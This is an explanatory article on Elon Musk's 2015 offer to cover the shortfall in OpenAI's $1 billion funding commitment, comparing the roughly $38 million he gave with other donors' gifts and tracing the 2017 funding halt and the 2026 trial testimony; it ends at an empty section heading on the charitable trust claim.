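# Elon Musk's 2015 offer to cover the shortfall in OpenAI's $1 billion funding commitment

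## What Musk offered in 2015 and what OpenAI announced

OpenAI launched as a nonprofit research laboratory on 11 December 2015 and announced that day that its funders had committed $1 billion. Elon Musk had suggested that figure to two of his co-founders in an email on 22 November and told them he would cover whatever the other backers did not provide. OpenAI received far less than $1 billion. OpenAI (2024), which published the email shortly after Musk first sued, put his share at under $45 million and everyone else's at somewhat over $90 million.

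OpenAI (2025) named Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever as founders in a later court filing. Musk was chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which funds and coaches very young startups. Brockman had been chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company, and took the same job at OpenAI. Sutskever left Google to become OpenAI's research director. Musk and Altman co-chaired the organization.

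On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the same message, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman also suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under YC, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was "Probably worth a conversation".

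Pay made recruiting difficult. The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show Brockman offering recruits a salary of $175,000 in November 2015. By his account a few months later, Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was preparing "massive counteroffers" for the whole team. A researcher turning down that much money would want some sign that the new laboratory could last. Musk wrote to Altman about the launch announcement on 8 December, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

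### The figure in the emails

Altman's first detailed plan, from June 2015, included a building, a team of seven to ten people and five proposed governors (himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz), but no budget.

Altman raised specific sums with Musk in October, in an exchange that became Exhibit 7 at the 2026 trial. Field paraphrases it in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, The Verge's running list of exhibits, reporting that Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment by Musk and asked whether Musk could donate an additional $30 million over the next five years. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later statement that Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million in total. Perhaps $100 million was the target for all donors and $30 million the request to Musk, but in Field's paraphrase both sums are requests to Musk, so the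 October split remains uncertain.

Musk's answer is clearer, because Field quotes it. He wanted to discuss governance first, called it "critical", and said he did not want to fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction". Tech Emails, a searchable archive of court documents, has the same line. So in October Musk was making his funding conditional on who would control the laboratory. Altman also told him that Gates had not yet committed and that Mark Zuckerberg, who had his own AI laboratory at Facebook, probably would not.

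In November, after a call with Brockman, Musk told Altman that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement" and proposed an independent charity. On 20 November Altman sent a plan for "YC AI", a Delaware nonprofit with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board. Musk objected that it sounded like a YC subsidiary and added that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI later published this remark as evidence that he had questioned the nonprofit structure from the beginning. Neither man mentioned a funding total in that exchange.

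Two days later, at 6:11 p.m., Brockman emailed Musk a link to an early draft of the launch announcement, copying Altman. He asked about the tone and attached the standard offer letter. Musk replied at 7:48 that he liked the draft but wanted it to focus less on YC and appeal more to the general public. He wrote that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M" to avoid sounding hopeless next to what Google or Facebook were spending, and suggested, "I think we should say that we are starting with a $1B funding commitment." He then added the two sentences that matter most for the later dispute: "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The next line of the email is about bonuses in the offer letter.

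The $100 million figure appears in Musk's reply and in OpenAI's later description of the plan. It is not in Brockman's covering email, though it may have been in the linked draft.

Musk's email making the offer is dated 22 November 2015. When OpenAI later released the email, Entrepreneur also dated it to November. Accounts that place the offer in December confuse it with the public announcement. The December emails between Musk and Altman in the same compilation discuss salaries, Sutskever's decision to join and the opening paragraphs of the announcement, but not the $1 billion.

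### The announcement of 11 December

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), named nine funders. Six were people: Altman, Brockman, Musk, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, and the investor Peter Thiel. The other three were Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud computing business), the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz, whom Altman had proposed as governors in June, were not among the named funders.

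OpenAI announced that the nine funders had together "committed $1 billion" and that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". It did not say how much each funder had committed or by when they would pay. A reader in 2015 could not have told whether the nine had split the sum or one of them was backing nearly all of it.

OpenAI has changed at least one sentence of the post since. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, a reprint for the Future of Life Institute, has the founders hoping to see AI distributed as broadly "as is possible safely", and the word "safely" is absent from OpenAI's current page. The funding passage looks stable, though. Fortune (2015) reported the $1 billion and the "tiny fraction" on launch day, and described the laboratory as having several backers. (Fortune also wrote of the $1 billion as "donated", which goes further than OpenAI did. A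 commitment is a statement about future money.)

Brockman wrote privately to Marissa Mayer, then chief executive of Yahoo, to ask for a donation. He told her he was personally giving $100,000, which was one ten-thousandth of the announced total. The Verge's courtroom report *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI* adds that he did not end up donating the money.

OpenAI's launch post lists nine funders, with Musk third, and gives only a combined total. Several reports of the 2026 trial nevertheless attribute the whole $1 billion to Musk. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) incorrectly says that the nonprofit announced at its launch that Musk had committed to eventually donating as much as $1 billion. Ruwitch (2026), covering the trial for NPR, wrote that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed the point that Musk "had pledged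 $1 billion". That claim is easier to defend because it concerns Musk's own words rather than the announcement. Musk conceded on the stand that he had said he would commit "up to a billion dollars", as The Verge reported in *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). But he had privately offered to cover only what others did not give, so he would have had to provide the full $1 billion only if nobody else gave anything. In April 2016 he described OpenAI to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a nonprofit "funded by me and a few others".

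Musk's private offer explains how OpenAI could announce a round number without publishing any individual pledge. If he covered whatever the other eight funders did not, the total came to $1 billion regardless of how much they had promised. Without that offer, the claim was true only if their pledges and any fixed sum from Musk happened to add up to $1 billion. OpenAI made the connection in its 2025 filing. Its lawyers wrote that OpenAI "accordingly announced" that its donors had committed $1 billion, directly after a passage about what Musk had proposed, most of which is redacted in the public version.

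### Three readings of the offer

Musk's offer does not specify when he would pay or whether anything could release him from paying. It can be read as a promise to pay whatever part of the $1 billion the other backers did not provide, as a maximum amount OpenAI could draw on as it needed money, or as reassurance meant to make Brockman and Altman comfortable publishing the $1 billion figure.

The wording favours reading the offer as a promise. "I will cover" states what Musk would do, and "whatever anyone else doesn't provide" sets no limit on his share except the $1 billion total. "This is real" seems to answer a suspicion that the figure was for show. The reply also omits the governance condition from October. If the offer was a promise, Musk took on a large liability of unknown size, because he could not know in November how much others would give. Other donors eventually gave somewhat more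 than $90 million, so his share would have been roughly $900 million. It would be odd to take on a debt of that size in a reply about a blog post, with no schedule, but Musk was so rich that this is only weak evidence against a promise.

Most of the support for reading the offer as a ceiling comes from outside the email. OpenAI told the public that it would spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years, so nobody expected $1 billion to arrive at once. On 25 February 2016, less than three months after the launch, Altman wrote to Musk about OpenAI's financial needs. Tech Emails quotes him asking whether Musk could do "$20MM a year" for each of the next three years. His request came to $60 million, or 6% of the announced total. At trial, Musk used the phrase "up to a billion dollars", which describes a ceiling almost exactly.

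However, Musk used the phrase "up to" more than ten years later, under cross-examination by the lawyer for a company he was suing. The wording in the 2015 email is "starting with", which if anything makes $1 billion sound like a first instalment. Altman's request is also consistent with a promise to pay the full shortfall over many years, since Altman could have asked for a modest amount first even if Musk had committed to paying the rest later. The request does suggest that the founders did not expect the whole sum soon.

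The email's purpose supports reading the offer as reassurance. Musk was commenting on a draft announcement, and he recommended what "we should say" because of how $100 million would sound. He gave no budget that came to $1 billion, and the early payroll was tiny by comparison. The launch post lists nine founding staff, including Brockman and Sutskever. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries to $275,000 the day after launch, and nine salaries at that rate come to about $2.5 million a year. The actual payroll will have differed because Brockman listed three people as special cases, and computing costs were additional. When OpenAI released the emails, Fortune (2024) similarly interpreted them as Musk pushing the company to be more ambitious in its fundraising.

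The phrase "This is real" is again hard to explain if Musk only wanted a bolder press release. He would have had no need to write it, or to say who would pay if the others did not. His reassurance also depended on a commitment, because Brockman and Altman could honestly announce $1 billion on the strength of his word only if they took him to mean it. He may well have meant it and expected never to pay most of it, much as people do when they guarantee a relative's loan.

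From the wording alone, the most natural reading seems to be that Musk promised to cover the shortfall, most plausibly by paying as OpenAI needed the money. The two readings differ in what Musk owed if he stopped giving while OpenAI still needed funds, or if OpenAI never asked for the rest. The email sets no terms for either case, and the published thread ends there, with no reply from Brockman or Altman asking for them.

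## How much Musk and the other backers gave

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He gave $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017" and paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's office space from September 2016 to September 2020. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out these payments, which neither side disputed, in a 15 January 2026 ruling in Musk's federal lawsuit against the company (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

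Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, or five quarterly gifts. The judge's wording could suggest eight, one for each quarter of 2016 and 2017, but eight would have totaled $40 million before rent. Robertson (2026) reports in The Verge that, according to a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony), the last quarterly gift came in May 2017. Five gifts ending then would have started around May 2016, which fits Courthouse News's account of quarterly payments lasting "about one year".

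Musk kept paying the rent for more than three years after his quarterly gifts stopped. After leaving OpenAI's board in February 2018, he gave just under $10 million for the office and nothing else, which was about a quarter of his total. He made his last payment on 14 September 2020. Robertson also reports that Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, testified about a summary of about 60 donations. Four years of monthly rent payments would account for most of them.

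Some press reports get the dates wrong. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports that Musk gave the whole $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, but by then he had made the five quarterly gifts and paid only about the first nine months of rent.

Musk also provided four Teslas for early employees. The two sides agreed before trial that the cars were a gift in kind to OpenAI, but Musk testified that he bought them at full price and gave them to the employees personally. The cars and some later upgrades were worth about $262,000, so the total rounds to $38 million with or without them.

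### The route through other charities

Musk made all his cash gifts to OpenAI indirectly. When he started giving, OpenAI did not yet have 501(c)(3) status, which makes gifts to an American charity tax-deductible. OpenAI told him to give to YC.org, another nonprofit associated with Altman. YC.org was acting as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor (an existing charity that receives gifts for a new one until the new one has its own tax-exempt status). YC.org assured Musk beforehand that it could grant the money to OpenAI.

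After OpenAI got its tax exemption, Musk gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which legally owns the money while the donor recommends where it goes. The donor gets the tax deduction when the money enters the account and cannot take it back. Musk's Vanguard account was older than OpenAI. An index of trial exhibits on Hugging Face lists a July 2014 agreement creating "The Musk Charitable Fund", and according to the index, most of his OpenAI contributions went through that fund.

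The charity holding such an account does not have to follow the donor's recommendation, but neither side identified a case in which YC.org or either fund failed to pass on Musk's money as he directed. OpenAI's lawyers still argued later that Musk had made no cash donations to OpenAI. Local News Matters reports that Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, traced the donations and testified that OpenAI had used all of them for the nonprofit's mission.

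This route also made Musk's total hard to establish from public filings. A grant from Fidelity's charity appears under Fidelity's name, whoever recommended it.

### The competing totals

On 15 March 2023 Musk posted that he had donated "~$100M" to OpenAI, and a week later he wrote that he had given "the first $100M". News organizations repeated the figure as fact. Mollman (2023), for example, put it in the headline of *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’*. In May, Musk told CNBC that he was unsure of the exact number but it was "on the order of $50 million".

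That month, TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* compared his claims with filings to the IRS and California's charity regulator. TechCrunch first looked for gifts it could identify as Musk's. His foundation gave $10 million to YC.org in 2016, and YC.org gave $10 million to OpenAI. YC.org's audited accounts showed that a single contributor, very likely Musk, provided $15 million of its $16.6 million revenue that year. TechCrunch therefore credited him with about $15 million, which would match three quarterly gifts in 2016, with the other two following in 2017.

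TechCrunch then calculated the most Musk could have given. OpenAI's nonprofit had received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021, and TechCrunch could attribute $75.8 million of that to other donors. That left $57.4 million, a generous upper limit because TechCrunch counted as zero any other donors' gifts whose amounts it could not determine.

The Musk Foundation gave Fidelity's charity $18.7 million in 2017 and 2018, and the charity gave OpenAI $7.8 million between 2018 and 2020. TechCrunch could not tell whose money the $7.8 million was, because the charity has many donors. Most of it was probably Musk's, since the 2026 ruling confirms that he gave through Fidelity, and he was paying a similar amount in rent over the same period.

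The $38 million falls between TechCrunch's two bounds. Bloomberg reported that Musk testified, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." When OpenAI's lawyer confronted him with the $100 million post, he answered that $38 million "was a lot of money". Robertson writes that Musk's deposition indicated the $100 million figure was a mistake, but does not quote the deposition.

Two other totals are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's 2024 figure of less than $45 million is consistent with $38 million, but would better fit the figure of about $44 million attributed to Musk's complaint. Neither the 2026 ruling nor OpenAI's public statements explain the difference of about $6 million between $38 million and $44 million. OpenAI's 2025 court filing gives the nonprofit's total as about $133.2 million, but the public version is missing the breakdown after the words "That included".

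The other donors' total gives some reason to prefer the lower figure for Musk. If he gave $38 million of the $133.2 million, the others gave about $95 million, which fits OpenAI's 2024 figure of more than $90 million for them. If he gave $44 million, they gave about $89 million, slightly less than OpenAI's figure. Gifts after 2021 could explain the difference, so this comparison is not decisive. But $38 million is also the figure in the undisputed record.

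### The other funders

The launch post named eight funders besides Musk. Most public information about their gifts comes from TechCrunch's reading of the filings, supplemented by testimony at the 2026 trial.

| Named funder | Known contribution | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | $3,784,637 | Loan of $3.75 million, forgiven with interest |
| Greg Brockman | None | Pledged $100,000 |
| Reid Hoffman | About $11 million | Cash, through his foundation |
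| Jessica Livingston | Not public | Not public |
| Peter Thiel | No record of a gift | None known |
| Amazon Web Services | Part of at least $800,000 given by Amazon and Microsoft | Cloud computing |
| Infosys | Confirmed a donation, amount not public | Not public |
| YC Research | None | None |

Hoffman's foundation gave $1 million through YC.org in 2016. TechCrunch also describes "a $5 million donation direct to OpenAI in 2017 and 2018", which could mean $5 million altogether or $5 million each year. TechCrunch's $75.8 million total for donors other than Musk adds up only if Hoffman gave $5 million each year, which brings his donations to $11 million. OpenAI has credited him with covering salaries and operations when Musk withheld money in 2017. His foundation also invested $50 million in OpenAI's for-profit venture, but that does not count as a donation.

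At the trial, Musk's lawyer showed the 2015 email containing Brockman's unpaid pledge and got Brockman to acknowledge that he held a $30 billion stake in OpenAI without having invested anything, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*.

The computing gifts were small compared with what OpenAI needed. Tax filings reviewed by TechCrunch show that its annual cloud bill rose from $2.3 million in 2016 to $7.9 million in 2017 and $30.6 million in 2018. Microsoft, which was not among the named funders, supplied discounted computing in 2016 in exchange for being named as a sponsor.

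The largest donors after Musk were not on the launch list either. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, gave $30 million in three equal instalments from 2017 to 2019. The money came through a nonprofit controlled by Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had proposed as a governor in June 2015. Another $30 million came from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Nobody has publicly identified the donor, and TechCrunch found no record of Musk or his foundation giving to that fund. These two sources provided 45% of everything OpenAI's nonprofit raised, about four times as much as the filings show for Altman and Hoffman together.

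OpenAI told TechCrunch that six people who joined its board when Musk left had also become donors, but it would not say how much they gave. After Musk's $38 million and the $75.8 million that TechCrunch attributed to others, about $19 million has no publicly identified source. Some of it may have come from Infosys, Livingston or Thiel.

The gifts that can be traced to the nine named funders therefore total about $53 million, including $38 million from Musk. Their real total could be as high as about $103 million, roughly a tenth of the announced commitment, if they gave all of the unidentified $19 million and one of them was also behind the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gift.

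Musk was complaining about the other funders by November 2017. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's notes from a meeting that month, in which Musk said he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions" and had thought he would be "one piece". He also said people named on OpenAI's website had not contributed, though he acknowledged that "dustin" had.

Musk's estimate of 70% was roughly right. By then he had given $25 million in quarterly gifts. Traceable gifts from others included $3.8 million from Altman, the first $10 million from Open Philanthropy and between $1 million and $6 million from Hoffman. These figures put Musk's share between 55% and 70%, depending on when Hoffman's 2017 gift arrived and whether Altman's loan counts as a cash contribution. Gifts from unidentified donors would lower that share. By the end of 2020, after the two $30 million gifts,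 Musk's share of all contributions had fallen to about 29%.

Musk's surprise at being the main donor is somewhat at odds with his offer to cover whatever others did not provide. At least one co-founder, Sutskever, had expected him to pay much of the cost. The Hugging Face index describes a text exchange between Brockman and Sutskever on 21 November 2015, the day before Musk made the offer, in which Sutskever worried about Musk's influence "since he'll be bankrolling it".

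### The size of the shortfall

The nonprofit raised between $128 million and $135 million. The lower figure is Musk's $38 million plus the minimum of $90 million that OpenAI reported from everyone else, and the higher is the sum of OpenAI's two rounded figures from 2024. The tax filings show $133.2 million, about 13% of the $1 billion commitment.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit company in July 2019 and received rights to as much as $20 billion of its profits. This investment was unrelated to the 2015 commitment.

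The other backers' contributions fell roughly $910 million short of the $1 billion commitment, or about $905 million short based on the tax filings. Musk gave $38 million, which was 3.8% of the commitment and about 4% of the shortfall. If his offer was a promise to cover the whole shortfall, he left about $870 million unpaid.

He also gave less than the much smaller amount Altman requested in February 2016, which was $20 million a year for three years. Musk's payments of $5 million a quarter matched that rate, which suggests that he had accepted at least the annual figure, and OpenAI's lawyers later described the quarterly contributions as "promised". Three years at that rate would have meant twelve payments totaling $60 million. Musk made five of these payments, and his total, including the rent, was $22 million less than that.

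## How OpenAI and Musk each explain the gap

OpenAI gave its account on 5 March 2024, in a post by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues. It compared Musk's $1 billion figure and his offer to cover the shortfall with what he gave, which was less than half of what the other donors gave together. In early 2017 the founders concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, would require billions of dollars' worth of computing a year. They and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. In the middle of those talks he withheld his funding, and Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations.

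If the facts are right, there is a strong argument that Musk has little basis to complain about OpenAI looking for money elsewhere after he stopped funding it. He chose the $1 billion figure and volunteered to guarantee it. He then stopped paying for the charity, which he co-chaired, when he and his co-founders could not agree on who would control the new company.

Even so, OpenAI's post did not accuse Musk of breaking a promise. It quoted a shortened version of his offer that left out "This is real", the sentence that most favours reading the offer as a promise, though OpenAI also published the full email. The post uses the $1 billion mainly to show that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, which somewhat weakens the complaint about Musk. If OpenAI needed billions every year, Musk paying in full would only have delayed the creation of the for-profit company.

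Musk says he stopped giving because he thought his co-founders were using his gifts to build a business for themselves. Ruwitch quotes him telling the jury that he was "a fool who created free funding for them to create a startup". He had written almost the same words to them in September 2017, so he did not invent this explanation for the trial. He had also given more than any other known donor, when several of the named pledgers had given little or nothing, and he kept paying the rent until 2020. According to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*, he testified that he was "a little unsettled" but took his co-founders' reassurances about the nonprofit at face value.

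### The cross-examination of 29 April 2026

William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, had also represented Twitter in 2022, when it sued to hold Musk to his commitment to buy the company for $44 billion.

Musk conceded to Savitt that he had said he would commit up to $1 billion. According to Bloomberg, Savitt asked whether he had ultimately contributed a billion dollars, and Musk replied that around 2017 he had grown concerned about OpenAI's direction and begun to lose trust in the team. When Savitt repeated the question, Musk said he had contributed his reputation, his ideas and other things of value, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told him to answer. Musk asked to hear the question again, and Savitt asked whether he had contributed "anywhere near $1 billion". Musk then gave a figure of $38 million.

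The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand* reports that Musk valued his total contribution at more than $100 million, including intangibles. There is good evidence that he contributed more than cash. On launch day he offered to phone any recruit who was wavering. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang to sell OpenAI an early Nvidia supercomputer, and Huang promised it one of the first. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), in The Verge's live coverage, report that he testified to calling Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get computing for OpenAI's project on the video game Dota 2. Brockman and Sutskever told him in September 2017 that they thought the nonprofit had succeeded because both he and Altman were in it.

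But Musk also took people and time from OpenAI. In June 2017, while on its board, he hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy for Tesla and wrote that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". By OpenAI's account, Karpathy, Brockman, Sutskever and another colleague had already spent significant time that year improving Tesla's self-driving software at Musk's request. Altman, another founder, also gave something other than cash. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman testified that he gave early employees equity interests worth a multiple of his $3.75 million.

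The larger problem for Musk is that he had offered funding. His reputation may have been worth $100 million to OpenAI, but it could not pay for salaries or computers. Even with that $100 million added to the $38 million, he covered only about 15% of the shortfall.

Savitt returned to the subject the next day. Musk acknowledged that no contract set the terms of his donations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). The $1 billion commitment was therefore backed only by an email. The lack of a contract also helped OpenAI, because Musk could not point to a written condition that OpenAI had violated.

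In the last round of questions, Savitt asked when Musk had stopped funding OpenAI, and Musk answered 2020. Asked whether that was when OpenAI broke the deal, Musk said no, he had been "uncomfortable". He testified elsewhere that he concluded only around late 2022 that OpenAI was breaking the deal. By his own account, he stopped his quarterly gifts about five years before he believed OpenAI had broken the deal. He was acting on a suspicion, which may be a good reason to stop making gifts but is a weaker reason to abandon a promise.

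### The order of events in 2017

Musk's last quarterly gift came in May 2017, so the next was due in August. OpenAI was about to increase its spending. On 12 July Sutskever asked Musk and Brockman to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible. The equipment would cost up to $12 million, and running it for a year would cost $5–6 million. Brockman met Musk the next day and afterwards texted Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk had "said do what we need to do" about the processors. He added that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure.

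On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top human players at one-on-one Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, and talks about a for-profit company became serious. Later that month Birchall told Musk in an email that he had "held off" on the usual $5 million and asked whether to keep doing so. Musk said yes, according to Field. Lawler and colleagues at The Verge quote another email, in which Birchall said a payment had been ready to go out when he learned that Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever he was pausing the money "until they came to terms" about OpenAI's future.

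Brockman described a harsher version at trial. In WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, he recalls an August 2017 meeting at Musk's mansion south of San Francisco, where he and Sutskever proposed sharing control of the new company. Musk refused, stormed around the table and said he would stop funding the nonprofit until the two of them quit. Zilis phoned that night to say it was not over. Brockman was a defendant recalling a quarrel almost nine years later, so his wording deserves some caution, but Birchall's emails confirm that Musk paused the money and told the founders why.

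The negotiations continued while the payment was on hold. On 13 September Musk emailed a proposal for a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as other investors joined. He added that he had a really good feeling about the discussions. A draft ownership table from that month gave him 51.2% of the shares and each of the other three founders about 11%. On 15 September Birchall, on Musk's instructions, registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

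Brockman and Sutskever pulled back on 20 September, writing to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied nine minutes later that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would "no longer fund OpenAI until you have made a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing free funding for a startup. Within an hour he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which he said were no longer on offer.

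OpenAI is right about the timing. Musk stopped paying about a month before he gave the reason he later repeated to the jury, and during that month he was negotiating for control of a for-profit company. His September explanation therefore does not account well for the August pause. He may already have worried that Brockman and Sutskever would leave, since on 28 August, after Zilis sent him their questions about control, he told her to "encourage them to go start a company". But Birchall's phrase about coming to terms reads more like bargaining than fear that they would leave.

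Musk's account is more convincing for the period after 20 September. On 22 September, Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not leave. They never gave that guarantee. In his notes of 6 November, which OpenAI published in 2026, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because it would be a lie if they created a for-profit three months later. He also expected Musk to say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. Musk had asked for a commitment that his co-founders privately knew they could not make, so he had some reason to withhold his money.

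But Musk wanted more than a promise to stay. OpenAI says that in early October Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that committing to the nonprofit, as Musk meant it, required them to give him two more board seats, agree not to quit for some time, and sign an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. Only the last two conditions protected him against funding someone else's startup. The board seats would have given him more control over the charity, which his 2015 offer had not required.

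When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI announced that he would continue to donate and advise. This was narrowly accurate, because he kept paying the rent. According to California Insider, Zilis testified that he "was still donating" around the time he left, and in November 2018 Musk told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the game company Valve, that he still provided "some financial support". But the quarterly gifts never resumed, and a reader of OpenAI's announcement would probably have assumed that its largest donor was still giving about as much as before.

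### Whether anyone asked Musk to pay

The 2017 halt explains only a small part of the gap. At $5 million a quarter, Musk would have needed about 45 years to cover a shortfall of roughly $910 million. To get near $1 billion, he would have had to give far more than he ever did, and presumably someone would have had to ask him to.

No published email shows anyone asking Musk to honor his offer. The closest is Altman's February 2016 request for a budget of $20 million a year for three years. The founders had several obvious occasions to bring up the offer later, including September 2017, when the for-profit talks collapsed and Zilis passed on their estimates of what a nonprofit could raise. Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars with a serious effort. Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions, and said Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy,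 might offer $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. None of these estimates included Musk's guarantee, which would have been worth more than all of them.

In January 2018, Musk wrote that expanding OpenAI would need "a major increase in funds donated". Brockman replied at length about fundraising, new board members and hiring, and did not mention Musk's earlier offer to cover the rest of the $1 billion.

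*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains only emails that the two sides filed in court or that OpenAI chose to release. The founders often talked by phone, so the others could have asked Musk to cover the shortfall without leaving a written record. But OpenAI had good reason to publish a written request if it had one, because an email reminding Musk of his offer, followed by a refusal, would have supported its account much better than the 2015 email alone.

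Brockman's November 2017 notes suggest that the founders had stopped expecting the money. He recorded Zilis asking how they would raise billions in a nonprofit, then a remark that "of course" Musk would not risk his own money because he would not give up on Mars. Brockman wondered why not, if Musk really believed AGI would change everything, but did not mention Musk's 2015 offer. Around then, Musk told him that nobody would give OpenAI the $10 billion it wanted.

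According to OpenAI's December 2024 post, Musk proposed a billion-dollar budget after the talks failed, on condition that OpenAI become part of Tesla. The founders refused. They may have stayed silent about the 2015 offer for a similar reason. They had just rejected his terms because the terms gave him too much power, and if OpenAI had depended on him for another $900 million, it would have struggled to deny him that power. This is a guess, but it fits their behaviour better than the idea that they forgot the offer.

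The fact that nobody asked Musk for the money matters most if he offered a maximum amount that OpenAI could draw on as needed. In that case he did not default on the money nobody requested, though he did stop the payments he was already making. If he had promised to pay the whole shortfall, he had to pay it whether or not anyone asked.

### Whether OpenAI was short of money

Savitt asked Musk whether he knew in 2017 that ending most of his funding would put financial pressure on OpenAI while it was trying to get more computing power. Musk repeated that he was losing faith in the organization. Under questioning from his own lawyer, he said that, as far as he knew, he had never left OpenAI unable to cover a critical expense. If that is true, Hoffman may be the reason OpenAI could cover those expenses.

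A rough estimate suggests that the halt in Musk's payments left a significant gap in OpenAI's budget, but one that other donors could fill. OpenAI had 55 staff in July 2017. If all of them earned the $300,000 in salary and bonus that it had offered new researchers in early 2016, the payroll came to about $16.5 million a year. Cloud computing cost another $7.9 million in 2017. Musk's $20 million a year would have covered most of this, but by December he had withheld two $5 million payments. Hoffman's foundation appears to have given $5 million that year, enough to replace one of them, and Open Philanthropy's first $10 million also arrived in 2017.

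The gap does not seem to have lasted long. Brockman wrote in his notes of 6 November that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He seems to have been drafting what to tell Musk, so he may have made the situation sound better than it was. OpenAI says Musk congratulated it in mid-January 2018 on a successful fundraise. Two weeks later, though, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay, a problem more money would surely have helped with.

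On 17 December 2018, 16 months after Musk stopped his quarterly gifts, Altman wrote to him that OpenAI "should have enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth". This is good evidence that OpenAI was not in danger of closing then, but weaker evidence that donations were enough, because Altman's estimate may well have counted on money from investors. He had been arranging investment in a capped-profit company, which limits investors' returns, since the spring. In March 2019 he told Musk that he had raised the first round, led by Hoffman and the investor Vinod Khosla.

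Musk thought OpenAI's plans were far too small. Nine days after Altman's reassurance, he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". The roughly $870 million he had not paid would have lasted almost six years at Brockman's upper limit for 2018, but less than one year at the rate Musk now thought necessary.

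## What the courts decided about Musk's money

Musk sued over the roughly $38 million he had given OpenAI. OpenAI never countersued for money he had offered but not given, so neither the judge nor the jury had to rule on his 2015 offer.

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. OpenAI published the email containing the offer five days later in its public reply. Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on the defendants' request to dismiss it. OpenAI noted this timing in its October 2025 motion for summary judgment (a ruling made without trial because no material fact is in real dispute). Musk sued again in federal court in August 2024. He and his AI company xAI eventually brought 26 claims, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them early, including one for breach of an express contract.

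In October 2025 the judge made Musk choose between two of his remaining claims, and he dropped the one that the founders had an implied contract. This probably kept the unpaid money from becoming a central issue in the case. In California, someone suing for breach of contract ordinarily has to show that he met his own obligations or had an excuse. If Musk had gone to trial on an agreement made in the founding emails, OpenAI could have argued that the agreement included his promise to cover the shortfall.

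Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). That left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (the claim that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit it got from him).

### The charitable trust claim

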